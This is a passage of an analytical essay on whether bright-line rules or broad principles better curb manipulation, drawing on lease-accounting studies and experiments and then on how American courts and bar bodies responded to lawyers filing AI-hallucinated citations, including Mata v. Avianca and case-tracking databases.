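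But precise standards helped auditors when the client had not designed the transaction around them. In such cases, auditors required a change in 62% of attempts under precise standards, compared with 39% under imprecise ones. Some clients subject to a precise standard seem not to have known the rule. In other cases, the auditor could point to text that banned what the client wanted. Under an imprecise standard, auditors often gave way because they couldn't prove that the client's estimate was wrong, or because the attempt lowered that year's profit and so looked cautious.

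Across all the attempts at earnings management, auditors required a change in 51% of those under precise standards and 39% of those under imprecise ones. They let 289 attempts pass, of which 191 came under imprecise standards and 39 were structured to meet precise ones. Structuring to meet precise standards was therefore a small part of the earnings management that these auditors remembered allowing.

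These figures can't show which kind of standard leads to less manipulation overall. Nobody knows how many transactions each kind covered, and the counts give a trivial adjustment the same weight as a huge one. Auditors may also have forgotten structured deals, or not regarded them as earnings management because the deals complied with the rules. A companion paper, *How Are Earnings Managed?* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2003), sorted the attempts at earnings management into expenses, revenue, mergers and other issues. The precise standards may have dealt with different subjects from the imprecise ones, and some subjects may be easier to manipulate however the standard is worded.

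### The case for bright lines

Supporters argue that bright lines make accounts comparable, since every company applies the same test. A reader who knows the 90% rule knows what "operating lease" means in any company's accounts. If the standard referred to "most" of an asset's value, one company might read that as 60% and another as 85%.

Bright lines also make it easier for auditors to refuse what a client wants. An auditor who relies only on professional judgement is in a weak position, because the client can usually find another auditor. Nelson cites a survey of 93 audit partners, who reported that unambiguous standards gave them more power in negotiations with clients. He also describes an experiment with members of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's audit. They were less likely to support the auditor in a dispute with management if the relevant rule was a matter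 of judgement.

The SEC staff replied that the comparability is often illusory. In the machine example, two nearly identical leases produce balance sheets that differ by $902,000. A rigid test can also put different kinds of deals in the same category. Detailed rules can protect managers as well as auditors, because managers who set out to mislead can say they followed the rules. The staff expected objectives-oriented standards, if well enforced, to keep judgement within a narrow range, but accepted that detailed rules may produce more uniform accounts in some narrow areas.

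The staff's reply is convincing for transactions close to a line but weaker for those further away. Any sensible reading would treat a one-year lease of an aircraft differently from a lease for the aircraft's whole life, and a bright line settles such cases with little effort. The staff went further and wrote that the drawbacks of bright lines would end up "inevitably swamping any potential benefit". The auditor survey does not support so general a claim, because precise standards had a clear benefit where clients had not restructured their transactions.

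Nelson suggests relying more on examples than on bright lines and adding a duty, enforced by regulators, to report the substance of a transaction. Companies would then be less sure that restructuring a transaction would work. But auditors would lose some of the clear bans that helped them resist unstructured attempts, so the approach depends on penalties that give both companies and auditors a reason to report accurately.

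### What changed in 2016

In 2016, the FASB and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) each issued a new lease standard, and most listed companies began to apply them in 2019. Companies now have to report an asset and a liability for operating leases too, apart from short ones. Investors had long asked for this change, according to the FASB's *Topic 842 Post-Implementation Review* (2024).

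In the machine example, both versions of the lease now go on the balance sheet, one at about $898,000 and the other at about $902,000. An extra $1,000 a year in rent therefore adds about $4,000 to reported debt, where under the old rules it added about $902,000. The boards achieved this mainly by making it matter less which side of the line a lease falls on, rather than by making the line vaguer. Companies in the United States still divide leases into two classes to decide how to report the expense, and they can still use the old percentages to do so. The American standard now uses the terms "major part" of an asset's life and "substantially all" of its value, but under its guidance 75% and 90% are a reasonable way to apply them.

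Some companies had to add large amounts to their balance sheets. The IASB's *Review of academic literature* (2025) covers a study of 74 European companies in tourism-related industries, whose reported liabilities rose by 31.3% on average. In a US study by Milian and Lee, the newly reported liabilities of companies in the top tenth for operating leases averaged 64% of total debt. These companies' share prices fell around the announcement, although notes to the accounts had already disclosed information about the leases. Milian and Lee concluded that investors had not paid enough attention to the notes.

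### New ways round the lease standards

The new lease standards also have boundaries. An article in the leasing trade magazine MonitorDaily listed several ways for a company to avoid reporting a lease liability. The company could use a contract that falls outside the standard, keep the lease under 12 months, or make the payments depend entirely on something such as sales or use.

Suppose the company in the example agrees to pay $150,000 a year plus a charge for each item the machine produces, which it expects to total $75,000 a year. The standards exclude most such charges from the liability, so the reported debt falls from about $898,000 to $599,000. If the company instead signs a three-year lease at $225,000 a year with an option to renew, it reports about $580,000, as long as it is not reasonably certain to renew.

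These two changes differ in substance. A shorter lease reduces the company's commitment and shifts to the machine's owner the risk that the company will leave. A variable payment reduces the commitment only if it actually varies. Heese, Shin and Wang (2024), whose study appears in the IASB review, found that variable payments hardly varied in a sample of large US companies. When revenue rose by 1%, variable lease payments rose by 0.135% and ordinary lease expenses by 0.12%. Variable payments were also about as predictable as operating lease expenses. More than 40% of the companies with operating leases reported variable payments, and putting these on the balance sheet would have raised total debt by an average of 7.1%.

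Some evidence suggests that companies changed their leases in response to the new standard. Christensen, Linsmeier and Wangerin, in *Do Reporting Incentives and Consequences Change under the New Lease Accounting Standard?*, studied US companies before and after it took effect. Companies whose financing costs were most sensitive to debt used more operating leases under the old standard. This tendency weakened under the new standard but did not disappear. These companies also shortened the period covered by minimum payments on new operating leases. According to the IASB review, the reduction was 22% and the sample was 227 companies from 2013 to 2020.

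Yoon (2022), another study in the IASB review, looked at US companies in the first year of the new standard. Short-term and variable payments rose from 9% of rental expenses in 2018 to 24% in 2019 among companies that relied heavily on leases and those with little debt. This rise doesn't by itself prove that companies rewrote their contracts. Some of it may come from better reporting, because the new standard required companies to identify these payments separately.

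Relabelling a lease as a service is harder to measure. In Kunkel's example, a company that leases cars could replace the right to use particular cars with access to a changing fleet, and add enough maintenance and other services to persuade its auditor that the whole contract is a service, which stays off the balance sheet. Kunkel argues that the new international standard, IFRS 16, has led companies to shift from evading precise rules to bending interpretations. The example is hypothetical, though, and the IASB's *Feedback analysis* records that only "a few" users of accounts saw opportunities of this kind.

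Some companies bought assets instead of leasing them. Li and Venkatachalam (2024), also in the IASB review, compared 14 listed airlines with 14 private ones and found that the listed airlines cut their use of operating leases by about 7% to 10% and bought aircraft instead. The listed airlines then had more idle capacity and flew shorter routes. Buying an aircraft puts the asset and any loan on the balance sheet, so the airlines weren't gaming the rules, but the results suggest that an accounting change can push companies into less flexible arrangements. In a larger study of equipment leases and purchases, listed companies also cut their operating leases more than private ones did, but their productivity ended up about 7% higher.

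Most companies seem to have changed little. In a sample of more than 10,000 companies in the United States and 28 other jurisdictions, Altamuro, Chen and Li (2024) found that 80% stayed in the same half of their country's ranking by use of leases. The IASB review also reports that companies with many leases became easier to compare with those that borrow to buy, both among US companies and in all 19 jurisdictions outside the United States that Sarquis and colleagues (2025) studied. But a study of three airlines found that they chose different lease terms for aircraft they used in similar ways, so their liabilities were still hard to compare.

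The reform also brought new costs because companies now have to measure leases that they once expensed. One US study in the IASB review estimated that companies advertised an average of 4.5 extra accounting jobs while preparing for the change, at a cost of about $450,000. *FASB Issues Post-Implementation Review Report for Its Leases Standard* (Garwood, 2025) reports that the FASB's review found that investors got better information but many organisations faced an unexpectedly heavy burden. Most respondents to EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on accounting standards, also thought that IFRS 16 broadly worked but was expensive to apply.

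The IASB made the final decisions in its *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 16 Leases* in July 2026. It will look for cheaper ways to remeasure lease liabilities and set discount rates, but has not yet decided when to start (IASB, 2026).

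## Do people behave better under principles?

The auditor survey couldn't separate the effect of a standard's wording from the effect of its subject, because precise and imprecise standards often cover different transactions. Experimenters can give everyone the same transaction and change only the wording. They record who chooses the accounting treatment that makes the company look better, which researchers call "aggressive" reporting. In the best-known experiments, participants reported less aggressively under principles, but this effect weakened or reversed in others that changed the participants' incentives, who reviewed their decisions or how subjective the question was.

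### The basic lease experiment

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked people who prepare company accounts to classify a lease as operating, which would keep the debt off the balance sheet, or capital. Of the 49 who received the American rule, under which a lease is capital if it covers at least 75% of the asset's life, 61% chose an operating lease. Of the 47 who received the international wording, which sets the threshold at "the major part" of the asset's life, 15% did.

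The researchers attributed this large difference to what people expect to have to justify. A company within a numerical limit can cite the limit, while one that reads "the major part" generously has to defend that reading to auditors and regulators who may disagree. Participants' answers to follow-up questions supported this explanation. Those given the vaguer wording were more cautious partly because they worried that regulators would second-guess them, and partly because they wanted to report the economic substance of the lease.

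A later version of the same task, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, shows how people can disagree about a 75% test. The lease ran for seven years, and the company could renew it for an eighth. Participants had to judge whether the renewal rent was a bargain, because the extra year counted only if it was. If the asset lasted ten years, for example, a seven-year lease would cover 70% of its life and an eight-year lease 80%. Participants with the rule could therefore get the answer they wanted by deciding that the rent was no bargain. The experiment tests whether people bend an estimate that feeds into a rule. It doesn't test whether they rewrite the contract, which is the most notorious way of getting around a bright-line rule.

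Participants also read the vaguer wording as stricter than the 75% rule. Those who had worked under "the major part" told Hunter and colleagues that it meant about 63% on average. A lease covering 70% of an asset's life would be a capital lease on that reading but an operating lease under the 75% rule. Some of the caution that researchers attribute to principles may therefore come from a lower threshold. Hunter and colleagues' own results held when they controlled for this statistically. When they kept only the 26 people in the principle group who put the figure between 70% and 80%, the pattern was similar but the evidence for it was weaker.

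The results of the original experiment fit Braithwaite's prediction about agreement. Two people picked at random from the principle group would have classified the lease the same way about three-quarters of the time, compared with about half the time in the rule group. But people in the principle group may have agreed because they were all being cautious, rather than because they shared a precise understanding of the text.

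An earlier experiment gave a weaker result in the same direction. Psaros and Trotman (2004) asked participants whether a company had to include another entity in its accounts. According to Hunter and colleagues, slightly more people left the entity out under a rule than under a principle.

### Incentives tied to the long term

In the original lease experiment, the company's executives stood to gain from higher profits that year. Hunter and colleagues tested whether the result would hold if those incentives changed. Their 135 participants, 59 from the United States and 76 from Bangladesh, had an average of 18 years' experience, and more than half were chief financial officers. Each played the controller, or head accountant, of a company that was about to fall just short of analysts' profit forecast. An operating lease would bring profits up to the forecast.

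The researchers told half the participants that executives received much of their pay in shares they could sell at any time. They told the others that executives had to keep the shares for at least five years. Within each half, some participants worked under the 75% rule and some under "the major part". They then marked their decision on a scale from 1, definitely an operating lease, to 10, definitely a capital lease. The last column of the table, which follows from the study's regression results, shows how many chose 6 or more:

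| Executives can sell their shares | Wording | Participants | Average score | On the capital side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | Principle | 35 | 6.93 | 23 (66%) |
| At any time | Rule | 35 | 5.60 | 16 (46%) |
| After five years or more | Principle | 32 | 5.09 | 12 (38%) |
| After five years or more | Rule | 33 | 6.39 | 19 (58%) |

When executives could sell at any time, the principle led to more cautious reporting, as in the original experiment, but the gap was 20 percentage points rather than 46. When executives had to hold their shares, the rule led to more cautious reporting by the same margin. Across both halves, about 52% of the principle group and 51% of the rule group chose the capital side, so the wording made no overall difference.

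The evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for either gap on its own. If incentives had no influence on the effect of the wording, a reversal this strong would occur by chance about 2.6% of the time. The gap in each half of the experiment is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Changing the incentives clearly affected people who worked under the principle, but the smaller change under the rule could easily be due to chance.

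It is harder to explain why long-term incentives would make people less cautious, since executives who can't sell their shares for five years should care less about this year's forecast. Hunter and colleagues suggest that participants thought instead about the company's long-term liabilities, which an operating lease would keep off the balance sheet, and used the principle's flexibility to help their superiors. They also expected participants to worry less about regulators, who look mainly for attempts to raise short-term profits.

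The follow-up answers support only part of this account. Under the principle, the desire to report the lease's economic substance was weaker when executives had to hold their shares, and this explained some of the change in decisions. Concern about regulators explained none of it. The researchers warn that principles could increase manipulation now that many companies require executives to hold shares for a long time. One experiment with about 33 people in each group is weak evidence for such a broad warning, but it does show that the original result depends on more than the wording.

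### The person who checks the decision

How much people fear having to justify a decision should depend on who will ask about it. In a second experiment, Agoglia and colleagues varied the strength of the company's audit committee. A strong committee made participants more cautious under the precise standard but had no effect under the vaguer one. On this evidence, a principle could partly make up for weak oversight inside a company.

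Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, found almost the opposite when they varied the type of auditor. Their participants were experienced financial managers with a reason to keep a lease off the balance sheet. Each worked under either a principle or a rule and faced an auditor who was oriented towards principles, detailed rules or the client.

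The type of auditor did not affect the managers' decisions under the rule. Under the principle, managers were least likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet when the auditor also thought in terms of principles. Jamal and Tan concluded that a move to principles would improve reporting only if auditors changed their outlook as well.

The two experiments may have produced different results because one varied the audit committee's power to object and the other varied the auditor's view of what deserves an objection. An auditor's philosophy matters less when a company can point to a figure of 75%. It matters a great deal when the wording is "the major part", because an auditor used to percentage tests may apply one anyway. The participants in the audit committee experiment may also have been so cautious under the vaguer wording that a strong committee had little left to correct.

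Regulators are another kind of reviewer, and they can influence auditors as well as companies. *How does the strength of the financial regulatory regime influence auditors' judgments* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2013) therefore treats the strength of regulation and the form of the standard as separate influences on whether auditors restrain their clients. The evidence on how regulators affect people who prepare accounts is mixed. Fear of second-guessing helped explain the original lease result, but it did not explain decisions in any part of the experiment on executives' shares. Participants in that experiment said the economic substance of the lease influenced them more than regulators did.

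Participants in the lease experiments were also reacting to a reviewer who was only described to them. None of them had to negotiate with an auditor, look for a more accommodating one or pay a penalty. Schantl and Wagenhofer's model predicts that principles fail when penalties are too low to support them, and experiments with a hypothetical lease can't test that prediction well.

### Subjective questions

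Vague standards are also difficult for auditors, who need grounds for refusing what a client wants. *The Impact of Principles versus Rules Accounting Standards and Task Subjectivity*, a 2016 conference paper, reports an experiment with 80 experienced audit partners and managers. Each had to resolve an accounting issue with a client that had reason to report aggressively. The researchers varied whether the standard was based on principles or rules, and whether the issue was moderately or highly subjective.

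They expected principles to help auditors take a firm position on moderately subjective issues, where the economic substance is reasonably clear. They expected rules to help more on highly subjective issues, because a client can defend a wide range of figures. As predicted, rules led to more conservative judgements as the issues became more subjective. This fits the earlier survey, in which auditors often gave way under imprecise standards.

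The auditors also used more "integrative" negotiating tactics, which are meant to find a solution that suits both sides, under principles than under rules, especially on highly subjective issues. This could make the accounts more accurate, but an auditor looking for common ground with an aggressive client may concede too much.

Vagueness can mislead people who believe they are being honest. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for people's tendency to find evidence more convincing when it supports a conclusion they want to reach. Brink, Gooden and Kohli Mishra (2014), in *The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives*, predicted that an imprecise rule and ambiguous information would each make motivated reasoning easier. They gave participants a financial incentive to report aggressively and varied the precision of the rule and the ambiguity of the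 information.

The two factors reinforced each other when the information was moderately ambiguous, as Brink and colleagues had predicted. Moderate ambiguity seems to give people room to persuade themselves. Participants reported less aggressively when the information was highly ambiguous than when it was moderately ambiguous, which the researchers had also expected because people tend to avoid choices with unclear odds.

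An experiment by Peytcheva (2018) points the other way. It used a picture that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and paid participants in a way that favoured "rabbit". Some participants had detailed criteria for classifying the animal, and others had a general principle. According to Hunter and colleagues, the form of the guidance made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people gave the profitable answer under the principle.

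The ambiguous pictures may have been closer to the highly ambiguous information in the other experiment, where people also held back. This is only a possible reconciliation, because the two studies used different tasks and measures of ambiguity. Neither result contradicts the one for audit partners. People may become cautious when they have to put their name to an unclear answer, but a reviewer may find it hard to reject someone else's unclear answer without a rule.

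Experience seems to matter too. Cianci and Tsakumis (2023), in *Principles-based standards and accountants' financial reporting judgments*, asked accountants to apply a principle to a lawsuit that might lead to a gain or a loss. The more experienced accountants were more willing to record the possible loss and less willing to record the possible gain. All the participants used a principle, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rule would have narrowed the difference. But it suggests that tests on veteran finance chiefs may overstate how well principles work when junior staff apply them.

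### Leases in real company accounts

Outside the laboratory, managers can renegotiate a lease before anyone has to classify it, so a bright line could have a larger effect than in the experiments. The effect could also be smaller, because most real leases are far from the line.

Collins and colleagues (2012), in *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards*, found that companies using American standards reported a smaller share of their leasing as capital leases than companies using international standards, as the first lease experiment would suggest. They matched 32 large companies that used American standards with 32 that used the international ones and examined their leases from 2007 to 2009. The American group reported an average of 9% of its leasing as capital leases in both 2008 and 2009, while the international group reported 12% in 2008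 and 14% in 2009. The medians differed more, at 3% for the American group and 10% for the international group in both years. Ten companies in the American group reported no capital leases, compared with four in the international group.

Companies in the two groups leased about the same proportion of their assets, so the American group was not simply leasing more. Collins and colleagues also found little evidence that vaguer wording made results more varied, and some that it made them less varied. But bright lines were not the only difference between the two standards, because the international one also treated a lease as capital if the asset was so specialised that only the company leasing it could use it. This probably affected few leases. Tax and bankruptcy law also differed between the two groups.

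Henderson and O'Brien (2017), in *The standard-setters' toolkit*, found no comparable effect. They studied retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their main data covered the years around when Australia and the United Kingdom switched from national to international standards, and one test used Canada's later switch. They separately tested the effects of explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle and of leaving out bright lines. Neither materially increased the use of capital leases.

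Part of the disagreement may be about size, since a difference of three to five percentage points in the average can be detectable but too small to call material. The studies also made different comparisons. Collins and colleagues compared different companies under different standards, so national differences could account for some of their result. Henderson and O'Brien could also compare the same country before and after it changed its standard, which removes many fixed differences between countries and tests more directly what a standard-setter can achieve by rewriting a standard.

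The choice of industries probably matters as well. Suppose a retailer rents shops for 20 years in buildings that should last 60. Each lease covers a third of the building's life, which is clearly not "the major part", so the new wording doesn't change the lease's classification. But if a manufacturer leases 100 machines and ten of the leases cover between 63% and 75% of a machine's life, the new wording could reclassify up to ten leases.

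British retailers were close to the first case. *Operating lease finance in the UK retail sector* (Goodacre, 2003) found that land and buildings made up 98% of the assets they held under operating leases. These leases were worth 3.3 times the retailers' long-term debt on the balance sheet, while capital leases were negligible. A sample with many such companies contains few leases that a change in wording could reclassify. This explanation doesn't work as well for the transport companies, whose vehicles and aircraft wear out much sooner than shops.

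People may also keep using a number after it is removed from a text. Canada's standard for private companies describes the thresholds as "usually" 75% and 90%, which leaves room for exceptions. According to BDO's *ASPE IFRS Comparison Leases* (2012), an accounting firm's guide, accountants generally treated them as bright lines anyway. Accountants who used the old international lease standard also borrowed the American percentages. In the experiments, participants with the principle saw only the words "the major part" and had to decide alone, while accountants at work have colleagues, manuals and earlier decisions to copy.

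Many companies also have reasons other than appearances to prefer operating leases. The UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Judson Caskey and N. Bugra Ozel that found business strategy was the main reason American companies used them. US bankruptcy law treats an operating lease as a rental, so the owner of the leased asset may avoid the long court proceedings that lenders and owners of assets under capital leases face. A company that values this arrangement will keep it under any accounting standard.

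Companies can respond strongly to a new lease standard when it changes what they have to report. Imhoff and Thomas (1988) showed that after the American standard of 1976, companies that had relied on capital leases moved towards operating leases. The standard had bright lines that companies could use to keep leases off the balance sheet, but it also gave them a new reason to do so, because it moved capital leases there from the notes.

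### Reported earnings as a whole

Researchers have also looked beyond leases for effects on reported profits in general. Folsom, Hribar, Mergenthaler and Peterson (2017) scored American accounting standards by how far they relied on principles. Hunter and colleagues note that the standards on derivatives, pensions and the retirement of assets scored as heavily rules-based, while those on inventory and revenue relied largely on principles. Folsom and colleagues found that companies more affected by the principles-based standards reported more informative earnings.

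This is some evidence that managers use discretion to inform investors as well as to mislead them. All the companies were American, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between countries that complicate the lease studies. But a company's business largely determines which standards affect it. A company with many derivatives and a large pension scheme may have earnings that are hard to predict under any standard, and standard-setters may have written detailed rules for derivatives and pensions because they were already difficult to account for. Adjusting statistically for differences between companies can reduce this problem but is unlikely to remove it.

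Studies of profits can also miss manipulation outside the accounts. A company that can't adjust an estimate may delay maintenance or cut research to reach its profit target. *The impact of principles-based vs rules-based accounting standards on reporting quality* (Sundvik, 2019) therefore looks at financial misconduct and unusual cash flows as well as accruals, the accounting entries that make profit differ from cash flow.

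The experiment on executives' shares shows why these wider measures are useful. Besides classifying the lease, participants could change the company's research and development budget. All four groups cut it by about $1 million on average, apparently to reach the profit target. The wording of the lease standard made no detectable difference to the cuts, so a researcher who looked only at the lease would have missed them.

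### Instructions outside accounting

Participants in the accounting experiments generally had a reason to avoid what the standard required. Many professionals who face a new technology simply don't know what to do. *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (Boussalis, Feldman and Smith, 2017) tested instructions in a setting closer to theirs. People edited a document, and the study measured their compliance with the instructions separately from the quality of their work.

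Participants in the experiment received either general or detailed instructions, with or without a reference to good faith, and with or without a review of their work. This produced eight combinations. The researchers expected detailed instructions with a review to improve compliance but damage performance and trust. They expected detailed instructions with a reference to good faith to work better, because people would learn what was wanted and also feel committed to doing it.

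The editors performed better with detailed instructions than with vague ones. Boussalis and colleagues limit this conclusion to tasks, such as editing, in which people need information and guidance. The finding runs against the common worry that people given a list of rules will follow it and stop thinking. The editors had much less to gain from evading their instructions than a finance chief with a profit target, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether people game rules. It is more relevant to a lawyer or doctor who wants to use a new tool properly and has only a general duty of competence to go by.

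## Did broad ethical duties keep lawyers from misusing AI?

American lawyers had little more than a general duty of competence to guide them when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The American Bar Association had responded to new technology with principles for more than two decades, and it did so again with generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Some lawyers soon filed briefs citing court decisions that didn't exist. Because briefs are public and anyone can look up a citation, these filings are an unusually visible test of whether broad duties prevent misuse, though they cover only one kind.

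### Email before AI

The first American guidance on email was quite specific. Some states initially required lawyers to encrypt confidential email or get the client's consent before using it, according to an article from the State Bar of California. States soon began to approve ordinary email without these requirements, because federal wiretap law protected electronic communications and gave lawyers grounds to expect privacy.

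In Formal Opinion 99-413 (1999), the ABA's ethics committee also concluded that lawyers could send client information by unencrypted email, but advised them to consult the client about highly sensitive material. It reasoned that email offers a reasonable expectation of privacy, as post, landline calls and faxes do. The opinion worked much like a safe harbour within a broad duty of confidentiality, and the committee tied it to the technology of the time.

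In 2012, the ABA added the words about the "benefits and risks" of relevant technology to its comment on competence. The commission that drafted them described them as a reminder, not a new obligation. The ABA also revised its confidentiality rule that year. LawSites (2017), a legal technology blog, lists both changes among the reasons the committee revisited the subject of email in Formal Opinion 477R (2017).

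That opinion replaced the general approval with a case-by-case assessment. Lawyers now had to weigh how sensitive the information was, how likely it was to leak, what extra safeguards would cost, and whether they would get in the way of the work. A lawyer confirming the time of a meeting could still use ordinary email, but one sending a client's unreleased product design might need encryption. Colorado Legal Ethics' *ABA Issues Updated E-mail Guidance* (2017) points out that the committee had resisted that conclusion in 1999. LawSites reports that the committee still declined to set a bright-line rule for when encryption is necessary.

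Guidance on email thus became less definite over time, from "encrypt" to "no need to encrypt" to "it depends". This doesn't fit the prediction that repeated questions turn a principle into something like rules. The guidance probably changed because the threats changed and encryption became cheap. Opinions are at least easy to change. The committee issued its 2017 opinion on 11 May and revised it eight days later.

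### What Formal Opinion 512 asks of lawyers

The committee published Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, in July 2024, 20 months after the release of ChatGPT. It created no new duties and instead explained how existing ones apply:

- Competence requires a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can and can't do, but not expertise in AI. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants summaries of a large set of contracts, for example, might not have to read every contract if the tool has already done well on a smaller sample that the lawyer checked by hand.
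- Confidentiality requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters the client's information into a "self-learning" tool, which might later reveal it to other users. A standard paragraph in the engagement letter isn't enough.
- Communication requires lawyers to tell clients about their use of AI if the clients ask, or if its output will influence a significant decision, such as a forecast of how a lawsuit will end.
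- Candour towards the court requires lawyers to check AI output, including citations, before filing it, and to correct any errors they have already filed.
- Supervision requires the managers of a firm to set clear policies on AI and make sure that staff have training.
- Fees must be reasonable. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes prompting a tool to draft a document may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Lawyers generally can't charge clients for learning to use a tool that they will use regularly.

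Some of these answers are nearly rules. Whether a lawyer needs consent depends mainly on how a tool handles data, and a client can check a bill against the advice on fees. The advice on competence leaves much more to the lawyer's judgement, such as how large a sample of contracts is enough.

By then, AI was already in fairly wide use. In the ABA's 2024 technology survey, 30% of respondents reported using it, according to a guide to Opinion 512 by the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026). Vaquill also notes that the committee mentioned "citations to nonexistent opinions" as a known problem but did not cite the best-known case.

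### Mata v. Avianca

That case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. His lawyers filed a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. They filed supposed extracts from the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

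In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to the judges whose names were on the fake decisions. He relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He objected mainly to the lawyers standing by the fake decisions after their opponents and the court had questioned them.

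The judge attached one of the fake decisions to his opinion as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first loaded the fake decision's full text with working links. Both corrected this within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected fakes.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the public database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. It lists court decisions that deal with AI "hallucinations", the false material that AI systems sometimes produce. The database held 129 cases from 12 countries around the end of May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. It had grown to 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert,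 2026) in the ABA's magazine.

The number of American cases grew just as quickly. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* used Charlotin's data to count 342 cases between June 2023 and October 2025, 299 of them in 2025. UNC Law Library reported 1,058 by the start of June 2026, and a second guide by Vaquill (2026) reported 1,492 by 10 October.

Penalties vary widely. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, writing that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs after finding fictitious citations in three filings. The highest monetary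 penalty in Burton's data was $31,100. An Ontario lawyer had to pay the provincial law society 31,150 Canadian dollars in costs, the highest such figure in Canada according to an expert interviewed for Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file fake citations still win their cases because they are right on the merits.

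### What the count can't show

Most of the people in the database aren't lawyers. UNC Law Library attributes about 60% of the American cases to people representing themselves and 40% to lawyers, so roughly 420 of the 1,058 cases of June 2026 were by lawyers, in a country with about 1.3 million lawyers. People who represent themselves have no professional code of ethics to follow, so their cases aren't evidence against the ABA's approach.

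The number of cases is also hard to interpret without the number of AI-assisted filings. If AI-assisted filings triple while cases of invented citations double, the error rate falls by a third. Lawyers' use of AI has grown quickly since 2023, but nobody publishes a count of AI-assisted briefs to compare with Charlotin's total.

Detection has also improved. In early 2023, few judges had reason to suspect that a cited decision might be made up. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look, and software can check citations automatically. Charlotin had to find cases from before April 2025 in retrospect, so he probably missed more of the early ones. Both changes would raise the total even if lawyers behaved as before.

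Many cases never reach the database. Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, though he makes a few exceptions for unconfirmed allegations he judged worth listing. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so the two totals aren't comparable. In early June 2026, Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. About two-thirds of Charlotin's American cases were federal, although state courts handle far more lawsuits, which suggests that many state cases go unrecorded.

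Charlotin's count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19%. He had logged only 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter, though he may later find more decisions from those weeks. He mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he told Robert that there aren't that many cases "all things considered".

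If he is right, neither principles nor rules had much to do with the improvement. Alternatively, lawyers may check more carefully after seeing colleagues punished, judges may no longer write about every fake citation, or the remaining errors may be harder to spot. UNC Law Library distinguishes plainly fake cases and quotations from "trickier" misstatements of what real cases decided, which an opponent can catch only by reading the decision.

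### Disclosure orders and Florida's signature rule

Some judges responded to *Mata* with their own rules. Within days of the first press reports, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against a traditional source. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania went further, requiring lawyers to disclose any use of "artificial intelligence" and certify that every citation was accurate.

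An order to disclose AI use is poorly suited to its purpose. It applies to a careful lawyer who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph and then checks every source. Read literally, Baylson's wording could even cover a spelling checker or an ordinary legal search engine. Yet such an order doesn't apply to a lawyer who copies a false citation from a colleague's old brief. And a lawyer who doesn't read the decisions cited in a brief may sign a certificate just as carelessly.

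The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar certificate in November 2023 but dropped it the following June, leaving lawyers under their existing duties. In *Fletcher v. Experian* in 2026, the court disciplined a lawyer over hallucinated cases. One case can't show that the certificate would have helped, and neither can national totals of false citations. A fair test would compare the rate of false citations per filing in courts with and without such orders, before and after they took effect.

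In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules so that anyone who signs a filing also represents that they have verified that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. The duty is the same whether a false citation came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or a typing error, so the rule should not need revision each time the technology changes.

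New York's courts took a similar approach in an October 2026 guide for lawyers. Lawyers don't have to disclose their use of AI, but they must verify every citation and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). A judge can ask for that record if a citation turns out to be false, though a careless lawyer could fill it in without checking the citations.

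Florida's rule differs from the older federal one mainly in leaving less room for excuses. Under Rule 11, a lawyer can argue that trusting a research tool was a "reasonable inquiry", and in early 2023 some lawyers may have believed it. Under Florida's rule, the lawyer has represented that the authorities exist, so can't easily use that defense. But the wording targets the errors of 2023. A brief can cite a real decision with the correct name and page and still misstate what the court decided. That might not violate a strict reading of "accurately cited", although the general ban on false statements of law would still cover it.

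### More specific guidance in 2026

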